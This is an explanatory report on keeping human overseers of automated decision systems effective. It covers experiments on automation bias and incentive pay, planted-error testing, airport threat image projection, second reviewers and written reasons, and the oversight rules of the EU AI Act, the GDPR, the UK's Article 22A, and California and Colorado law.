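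Qi and Wang are more optimistic about better AI. In their model, people have limited time to divide among projects. If they judge the AI accurately, they spend less time per project as it improves, complete more projects and have more successes in total. Performance can fall only if they overestimate the AI. The two models' results differ partly because they measure different things. Spending less time per project is a gain when there is always another project to start. But the benefits office has a fixed queue, so time saved on one refusal helps only if the overseer uses it to find errors elsewhere.

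### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less hard when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the correct answers without waiting to see how anyone did in a job.

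One group of recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or almost always, and the instructions specified which. All the recruiters received their usual hourly rate, which averaged $40.25, plus up to $20 depending on accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The main analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

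| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one. That fits the prediction that effort falls as a system improves, but not neatly, because recruiters with the better AI took about as long as those with no AI. Only the group with the worse AI took longer. The two AI groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

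The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the evidence on time. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI's quality had no effect). Dell'Acqua also combined each decision and the recruiter's confidence in it into a ten-point scale. The group with the worse AI did better on this scale, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit.

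Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes instead that the recruiters were not "asleep" enough. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its advice, so their changes lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. He also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure, because they described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well". He suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, but he has more confidence in the results on time and effort.

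Every recruiter could earn the same bonus, so the experiment shows how people respond to better AI when they are paid for accuracy, but not whether the bonus helped. The bonus was also small by the theory's standards. Spread evenly over 32 applications, $20 comes to about 63 cents per correct answer, less than a minute's pay. At that rate, spending ten more seconds on an application is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by about 18 percentage points.

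### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues changed the payment scheme itself. They began with a rule for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer:

accept if A ≥ H − λ/(γ + β),

where A is the chance that the AI is right, H is the chance that the person would be right after working out the answer, λ is the cost of that effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

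Suppose checking a refusal takes a benefits overseer ten minutes, and a correct decision is worth 100 minutes' pay more to them than a wrong one. The overseer will check only if their own judgement is at least ten percentage points more likely to be right than the system's. The system is right 95% of the time, so even a perfect overseer is only five points better and will accept every refusal without checking.

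To change this calculation, Holstein and colleagues proposed a bonus for people who work out the answer themselves and get it right. They asked 180 people in the United States to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. An AI suggested an answer and showed how confident it was. Participants could accept the suggestion or move to another screen and choose an answer themselves.

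The baseline group earned £0.06 for every correct answer. The "static bonus" group earned £0.03, plus £0.03 for choosing the answer themselves. The "dynamic bonus" group also earned £0.03, plus £0.06 for choosing the answer themselves on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
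| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people far less likely to accept the AI's suggestion, but accuracy barely changed overall. Some of the independence was only apparent, because when people in the static group chose to answer for themselves, they gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline group. One participant admitted solving tasks to collect the bonus even when the AI's recommendation was right. A benefits office that paid overseers for "independent review" could likewise end up paying them to repeat the system's decision.

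The dynamic bonus worked better because it directed effort to photographs where people could help. Its 7.4-point gain on those photographs is the most useful result for oversight. But participants found the work more demanding and completed fewer photographs. Based on the averages, they gave about 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with about 16 in the baseline group. The scheme also requires an AI whose confidence reliably predicts its errors.

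### A bonus for accurate fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus for accuracy on a more realistic task. They paid online workers by the hour to judge whether sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini were accurate. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI fact-checker. In the bonus version, workers received an extra hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

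Jain and colleagues analysed the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. People working alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI's search results and selected evidence, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The bonus did not significantly help people who also saw the AI's reasoning and judgements either.

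The bonus may have helped people with difficult sentences. The one sign of greater effort was that people working alone improved from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, but this was only just statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. The bonus did not protect people against misleading advice. Even when both groups could earn it, people who saw the AI's wrong judgements did significantly worse on those sentences than people working alone.

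The 80% threshold may have weakened the incentive. Someone who is right 68% of the time has less than a 10% chance of reaching 80% over 36 sentences, and may see no point in trying. Over six sentences, the same person has a 38% chance, but mostly through luck. The workers who used AI in the bonus version did the task a week later than those without a bonus, so other differences between the two weeks could have affected the comparison.

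### Why a bonus worked in an earlier experiment

In an earlier study, over-reliance on AI fell when researchers raised the bonus for a correct answer, a result that Jain and colleagues contrast with their own. The study appears in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which treats reliance on AI as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

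The tasks may explain much of the difference. Tracing a path through a maze shows whether the AI's exit is right, but a person can spend half an hour researching a sentence and still misjudge it because the sources conflict or the claim is ambiguous. Holstein and colleagues cite research on online workers by Ho and others, which found that performance pay improves quality only in tasks where more effort produces better work. In the benefits office, a bonus should therefore help more with errors like the miscounted back payment, which an overseer can check by redoing the sum, than with a refusal that depends on an ambiguous letter.

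The experiments also measured different things. A bonus that makes people more suspicious of all advice can reduce over-reliance without improving overall accuracy.

Paying people for accuracy can make them override AI advice more often without making them much more willing to admit doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI advice declined to answer 35% of the time when no money was at stake and 39% when it was. With AI advice, the figures were 1% and 7%. Payment for accuracy also made people more likely to override the advice. Overseers who are unsure about a case should often escalate it, and a bonus that mainly increases overrides would do little to encourage this.

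None of these experiments tested the contracting paradox at anything near the error rates that matter most. Dell'Acqua's two imperfect AIs were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases, and the AI fact-checker was wrong on about 40% of the 280 sentences. According to the theory, a given bonus should produce about eight times as much effort at an error rate of 40% as at 5%. Jain and colleagues' bonus had little effect even under those favourable conditions, which suggests that ability or the design of the bonus limited people's performance more than the rarity of errors did. A direct test would vary both the bonus and the error rate, include error rates of 1% or less, and record false overrides as well as errors caught.

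### Judging the office by its outcomes

Outcomes are more useful for judging the benefits office's review process than for setting one overseer's pay. If the office re-examined 100 upheld refusals a week, chosen at random, it would find about 34 missed errors over 13 weeks. That is enough to estimate roughly how many wrong refusals get through, and to show whether a large change, such as a new flag, has helped. But each of five overseers would average only about seven of those errors, too few to justify a bonus or a dismissal.

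To judge individual overseers, the office needs evidence that does not depend on how often the system happens to fail. It could plant known errors among the real files, as Yin and colleagues propose, or examine how each overseer reached a decision.

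## Testing overseers with planted errors and reviewing their reasoning

A planted error is a known mistake that a deployer puts among real cases to test whether the overseer catches it. Since the deployer decides how many to plant, it can measure the overseer's catch rate without waiting for the system to fail or for claimants to appeal. Under process accountability, a supervisor instead judges how the overseer reached a decision, regardless of the result.

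### Making the errors and keeping them harmless

The benefits office first chooses ρ, the share of files that will be planted. If ρ is 5%, it mixes about 53 planted refusals with each week's 1,000 real ones. Each of the five overseers then gets ten or eleven planted files a week, and together they spend about nine extra hours a week reviewing them.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors that the system really made and people later corrected, or altering a correct output to create new ones. The benefits office could take a refusal it reversed on appeal and change the names and dates. It could also take a claim that deserves approval and attach a refusal that wrongly counts a back payment as one month's income. Real errors look natural, but the office has only the ones that somebody found, which may be easier to spot than the rest. Altered files are quicker to produce in large numbers,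 but they can look artificial.

Planted errors can easily be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten to a paper. The first set was so basic that the models found nearly all of them, and making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In the benefits office, removing a page from a bank statement would test whether overseers notice missing information.

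When an overseer closes a planted file, the software records whether they changed the refusal, then tells them it was a test and shows them the error. It must hold back the decision letter so no claimant receives a planted decision. Old files with invented details are safer than live claims, because a real claimant would have to wait while the test ran. The file should contain enough evidence to expose the error. Otherwise, a conscientious overseer may telephone a real employer about an invented claim.

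### A bonus for each planted error caught

To avoid the rising cost of paying for correct decisions, Yin and colleagues propose paying a bonus, b, only when the overseer catches a planted error. If effort e again gives the overseer a chance e of catching an error and costs e²/2, the expected gain from a file is

ρbe − e²/2.

Balancing the extra bonus against the extra burden, the overseer does best at

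e = ρb,

up to the maximum of 1. The system's error rate, p, does not appear in the formula. The overseer can't tell a planted error from a real one without checking, so the effort applies to both. With ρ = 5% and b = 10, effort is 0.5 and the overseer catches half the errors. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per file, which is twice the cost of the effort.

| | System wrong in 5% of files | System wrong in 0.5% of files |
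|---|---|---|
| Expected pay per file, rewarding every correct decision | 9.75 | 99.75 |
| Expected pay per file, rewarding planted errors caught | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Real errors caught per 1,000 real files | 25 | 2.5 |
| Pay per real error caught, rewarding every correct decision | 390 | 39,900 |
| Pay per real error caught, rewarding planted errors caught | about 10.5 | about 105 |

As the system improves, the work per file no longer increases, but the work per real error still does, because the overseer does the same work to find a tenth as many errors. A deployer therefore still has to decide whether rare errors do enough harm to justify the search.

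The office could also plant errors in 1% of files and pay 50 for each one caught. Effort and expected pay would stay the same, and the office would have about a fifth as many errors to create. But each overseer's pay would depend on about two files a week, and the office would learn much more slowly how well anyone was doing.

The scheme depends on how likely overseers think a plant is when they open an ordinary file. If they put the chance at 4% instead of 5%, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can recognise every plant before doing any work, they have no financial reason to check the real files.

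Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations, combining it with a method for choosing which cases to send to people. They used data from an American survey about the 2020 election and data on proteins. Their method needed about 80% less money than three simpler methods on the survey data, and 70% less on the protein data, to produce equally precise estimates. Some of this saving came from choosing cases well. The method still did better when the simulated workers partly recognised the plants, and when they responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. But no people took part, and the simulated workers responded to payment by design, so whether real overseers would respond in the same way is an open question.

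### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have tested security screeners with planted threats for decades. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection (TIP), which inserts images of guns and other weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners search for weapons themselves rather than checking a computer's decisions, but like overseers, they must stay alert for something that almost never appears.

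TIP usually adds a false threat to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it added one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

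Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared each screener's threat image projection (TIP) score, the share of false threats detected, with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the false threats. TIP scores therefore help to rank screeners, but a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

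Some false threats are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample of TIP images, and according to Buser and colleagues, the screeners considered about a third unrealistic. Scores at the airport in the 2025 study also rose over the four years, but the data can't distinguish improvement in the screeners' skill from familiarity with the images, since the airport guaranteed to replace only a tenth of them each year.

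Feedback can also mislead screeners who see threats only as projected images, because they may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it added none. An overseer in a benefits office might likewise notice something odd in a file, learn that the file is not a plant and let the refusal through. The software should therefore reveal a plant only after the overseer has made a decision, and give no feedback on real files.

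### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Planting errors may also make people better at finding real ones, because people in laboratory searches miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

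Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but they were not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so the true average may be smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

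Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 planted displays, all containing a T, and gave feedback on them. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted displays raised the share of targets found in ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%.

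The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but every planted letter was a T, they found more Ts but not more Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often, which may explain the result. If the benefits office planted only errors involving income, its overseers might go straight to the bank statement and check the address no more carefully than before.

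Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every search. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback only on planted targets. The difference makes sense, because people who get feedback on every search mostly hear that there was nothing to find, while those who get it only on planted targets are reminded that targets exist. Planted targets without feedback also helped, but only for the letter that the researchers planted often.

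### Unfamiliar errors and false overrides

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error planted, not those "no one thought to seed". Suppose a software update makes the benefits system misread a new type of pension. The office can add that error to its planted set once somebody finds it, but until then its overseers could score well on the planted errors while missing the new one every week.

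A planted error also requires a case with a right answer, and a case that depends on an ambiguous letter may not have one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, face this problem with people who judge which of two AI answers is better. They propose checking whether each person's judgements are consistent with each other. In their model, a careless person chooses at random and so gives inconsistent answers. This check would fail in the benefits office, where a careless overseer upholds every refusal and is therefore consistent.

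False overrides are a more immediate danger. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but a T is easy to tell from an L, and the students hardly ever raised a false alarm. Benefits files are harder to judge. If planted errors made the office's overseers more suspicious but no better at telling wrong refusals from correct ones, and their catch rate rose from 50% to 60%, signal detection theory predicts that their false overrides would rise from 19 to about 34 a week. The office would end up with 54 wrong decisions instead of 44, more than the 50 it would have with no overseers.

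A bonus for catching planted errors makes this worse, because an overseer who reverses every refusal earns the maximum. Yin and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because it assumes workers never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The office could also plant correct refusals and deduct money when an overseer reverses one. If it planted equal numbers of wrong and correct refusals and made the deduction equal to the bonus, reversing everything would earn nothing.

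Airports also have trouble measuring false alarms. The TIP system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. A screener who rejected every bag could therefore get an excellent TIP score.

### How many planted errors are enough

The number of plants needed to estimate a catch rate is roughly

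n = 1.96² × h(1 − h) / m²,

where h is the catch rate, m is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a catch rate of 50% to within ten percentage points, the office needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 plants. With 53 plants a week, it can estimate the catch rate of all five overseers together in about two weeks. For one overseer, it needs about nine weeks, and the answer is still only that the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. Narrowing the margin to five points takes 384 plants per overseer, or about 36 weeks.

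The office needs even more planted cases in which the automated decision is correct. It needs about 750 of them to estimate a false override rate of 2% to within one percentage point.

Employers often want to compare people, so they need to know the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as screeners found fewer than 90% of them on average. Test specialists consider 0.7 acceptable for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

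Reliability rises with the length of a test according to the Spearman–Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7, or about 0.82. Over the four years at the airport, reaching a reliability of 0.8 required an average of 214 false threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 required 481.

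These numbers rose as scores improved. By the last six months, most screeners found nearly all the false threats, so their scores hardly differed, and a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them saw. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. The benefits office should likewise replace planted errors that everyone catches, but then it can't compare this year's scores directly with last year's.

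### Judging how the overseer decided

When a system is right 95% of the time, an overseer who accepts every decision without reading the files is also right 95% of the time. A supervisor who looks only at results will rarely notice, but asking which documents the overseer opened, what they calculated and what would have changed their mind can reveal the problem in a single file, even if the decision was correct. Judging the process also protects an overseer who checked everything but was deceived by a forged payslip from unfair blame.

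Experiments on other kinds of judgement give this idea mixed support. In 1996 the psychologists Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people made better judgements when they expected to answer for their procedure than when they expected to answer for their results. In three studies published in 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues found that answering for procedure improved judgement when people could add up separate pieces of evidence, but had no advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on another. If the same holds for overseers, answering for their procedure should help them more when they recalculate an income than when they interpret a landlord's letter.

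In a much longer experiment, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Those judged on their accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Judging people on their reasoning did lead them to share more useful knowledge. The forecasters eventually learned how their questions turned out, but overseers often don't learn how their cases turn out, so the advantage of judging people on accuracy may be smaller in a benefits office.

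In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias. Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The experiment did not test process accountability in the sense used here, but the finding suggests that it matters what people must answer for. It also gives a deployer a reason to ask about accuracy instead of speed.

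The effect of accountability may not carry over to professionals. In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Professionals may already expect to answer for their work, so a reminder may add little.

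### Sampled audits

In a sampled audit, someone re-examines a selection of finished files. Unlike planted errors, the errors in these files are the system's own, and they include kinds that nobody expected. But they are rare, with only two or three in a random sample of 100 of the benefits office's upheld refusals.

The auditor also has to be more accurate than the overseers. An auditor who worked as they do would find about one of those missed errors and fault about two correct refusals, so most of the auditor's objections would be mistaken. The office could avoid this by giving the auditor more time per file and permission to contact the claimant or employer.

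The office could also sample more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, as the EDPS recommends. If it audited 100 upheld refusals that its flag had marked, it would find about 18 missed errors. It should still audit some unmarked files at random, or overseers will learn that those are safe to ignore.

Records of how long reviews take can suggest where to look for careless reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex cases take no longer to review than simpler ones. Neither sign proves carelessness, since people also get faster with practice.

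An audit becomes a formality when the auditor checks only that every box is ticked and every file is signed. The office can detect this too by planting a few files with known mistakes in the audit sample and measuring how many the auditor catches.

### A second overseer

The four-eyes principle requires a second person to review a decision. The EDPS describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, both decide without knowing what the other thinks.

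The benefit depends on which files the second person sees and whose decision stands when the two disagree. The table assumes that each person in the benefits office catches half the errors, wrongly changes 2% of correct refusals and makes mistakes independently. In the harm column, a wrongful refusal counts as three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 50 | False overrides | Wrong decisions remaining | Harm | Extra hours a week |
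|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer per file | 25 | 19 | 44 | 94 | – |
| A second overseer rechecks upheld refusals and can reverse them | 37.5 | about 38 | 50 | 75 | 159 |
| A second overseer rechecks proposed changes, and both must agree | 12.5 | under 1 | 38 | 113 | 7 |
| Two overseers decide separately, and a third settles disagreements | 25 | about 1 | 26 | 76 | 177 |

Rechecking only the proposed changes takes little work and reduces the number of wrong decisions, but it blocks half of the good corrections. An office that worried mainly about overpayments might like the result, but its claimants would be worse off. Rechecking upheld refusals helps claimants, but produces as many wrong decisions in total as having no overseers. The parallel version reduces wrong decisions and helps claimants, but takes more than twice as much work.

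Real overseers don't make mistakes independently. Two officers who don't know that the software misreads back payments will miss the same files and see the same plausible reason for the refusal. That is another reason to pair a benefits officer with someone who knows the system. Becker and colleagues report mixed results from experiments on whether having two people search for rare targets reduces the misses that rarity causes.

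Sequential review easily becomes a formality. The first person may check less carefully knowing that a colleague will look again, and the second sees a signature and assumes the work is done. Former Cigna staff described "click and close" in a review of this kind, where doctors reviewed cases after nurses. Parallel review makes this harder because neither overseer has a colleague's answer to copy, but two overseers who both accept the system's answer will still agree, even when it is wrong. Recording how often overseers disagree, as the EDPS checklist advises, is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether they are right.

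### Written reasons

Written reasons let a supervisor judge the overseer's process without watching them work. They are most useful when they include details another person can check. "Reviewed and agreed" could be written about any file, but "The €1,500 deposit on page two covers five months, so her income is €1,200" shows that the overseer opened the statement and knew the rule, and a supervisor can confirm it in a minute.

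Overseers' written reasons soon turn into stock phrases if the software offers a menu of reasons or lets overseers paste in old text. An AI writing assistant could produce a specific and convincing reason for a file the overseer never opened. Fluent writers may also look more careful than they are, while an experienced officer who recognises a bad refusal at once may struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

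To guard against this, a supervisor could pick a few files the overseer has just closed and ask what the bank statement in each one showed. Similar questions would have identified the students in the spacecraft experiment who looked at readings without taking them in. The check takes a few minutes per file and works equally well for approvals and overrides, provided the supervisor has read the statement too.

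## What laws and regulators require of overseers and their employers

Laws regulate human oversight in two ways. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of some systems to appoint overseers. European privacy law and newer rules in Britain, California and Colorado instead make an organisation's duties depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision. Under the second approach, an organisation can reduce its duties by showing that its overseers took a real part, which gives it a reason to exaggerate their role. It therefore matters a great deal who must prove their involvement and with what evidence.

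### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for public benefits, credit or jobs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing and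 border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum and does not mention quotas, pay or appraisal. A benefits office could appoint trained officers with full power to override the system, rank them by speed and still appear to comply. A regulator who objected would have to argue that the officers lacked the necessary "support".

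Article 4 more generally has required providers and deployers, since February 2025, to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage such literacy, but its proposal kept the separate duty in Article 26 to train overseers of high-risk systems. Article 26 is therefore more important for overseers.

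Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must document that the system meets Article 14 and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. No article requires anyone to measure the overseers' accuracy. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and the assessment must describe their oversight arrangements. The benefits office could describe its arrangements accurately without knowing how often its overseers catch the system's errors.

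### Decisions "based solely" on automation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to overseers' work. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

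Official guidelines quoted by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. According to the Dutch authority, an Austrian court has ruled that organisations must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

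In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks used the result when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

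The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with it. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated the decisions as solely automated because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic.

The EU has since adopted the Platform Work Directive, a more specific law for companies like Uber, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override the decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment for doing this work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

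That protection reduces the personal risk of overriding a decision. It does less to help overseers who lack the time to find errors, apart from requiring enough staff.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

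The new law also permits solely automated decisions in more situations than before, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

Article 22A sets no standard for an overseer's training, time or pay. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fills some of this gap in its AI guidance, where it expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and to weigh it against other information. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated. It is sensible to treat a high agreement rate as a reason to ask for evidence, not as proof that reviewers failed to assess the outputs. Regulators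 also need to ask about different groups of files separately, because the ICO found that some hiring managers studied high-scoring applicants and barely looked at the rest.

The British approach allows more automated decisions, so it may reduce the temptation to pretend that overseers contribute more than they do. A deployer whose overseers add little can admit it and offer a review to anyone who asks, but many people don't ask. If the benefits office dropped its overseers and reviewed only contested refusals, and one in five wrongly refused claimants contested theirs, it could correct at most ten of the 50 wrongful refusals a week, compared with the 25 its overseers correct now.

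### California and Colorado

Two American states will apply new rules to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. One is California, whose privacy regulations cover technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

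These rules don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions, but any other business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The conditions cover reviewers' competence but not their time or workload, although a reviewer with two minutes per file could hardly analyse "other relevant information" in any depth.

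Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person makes that decision. It applies to fields including employment, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Someone who receives an adverse decision can request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable.

The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors. They must not "default to the system output". This in effect makes automation bias a legal failing, but the statute provides no way to measure it, and a high agreement rate alone does not prove it.

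Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules under the law on 19 November 2026. Under their central presumption, if a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the deployer reviews its output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the result. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes this provision.

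The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant factors include whether that person independently analyzed substantial information other than the output, and whether they had reasonably sufficient time, the authority to conduct a separate review, and expertise in the subject. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of this review, which it would lack if the manager had simply hired the top name on a ranked list.

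Under these rules, deployers need to be able to show that overseers had enough time for each decision. A deployer that required 1,000 sign-offs a week from one overseer would struggle to do so. Staney observes that recruiters have long recorded how fast they work but not how they decide.

A decision that departed from the system's output is weaker evidence than the other items on the list, because a deployer can cite it whether or not the override was right. An employer worried about the presumption might even encourage a few token overrides.

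The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone suffered discrimination. Rebutting it exempts the tool from the law for that use. Otherwise, the deployer must explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. If the applicant requests a human review, the deployer must complete it within 45 days, without help from AI.

An earlier version of the rules, the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required that reviewers be free from "steering" by upper management and protected from retaliation. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. A deployer that considered a review commercially unreasonable had to prove it with specific evidence.

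An example in the same draft shows how a review can satisfy a rule and still miss an error. A shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was too low, but need not examine the underlying evidence. A similar check in the benefits office would confirm that the software had added up a claimant's deposits as designed, but the €1,500 back payment would still count as one month's income. The draft called for a fuller review where the system lacked important information or the case was unusual, but claimants would first have to know enough to point this out.

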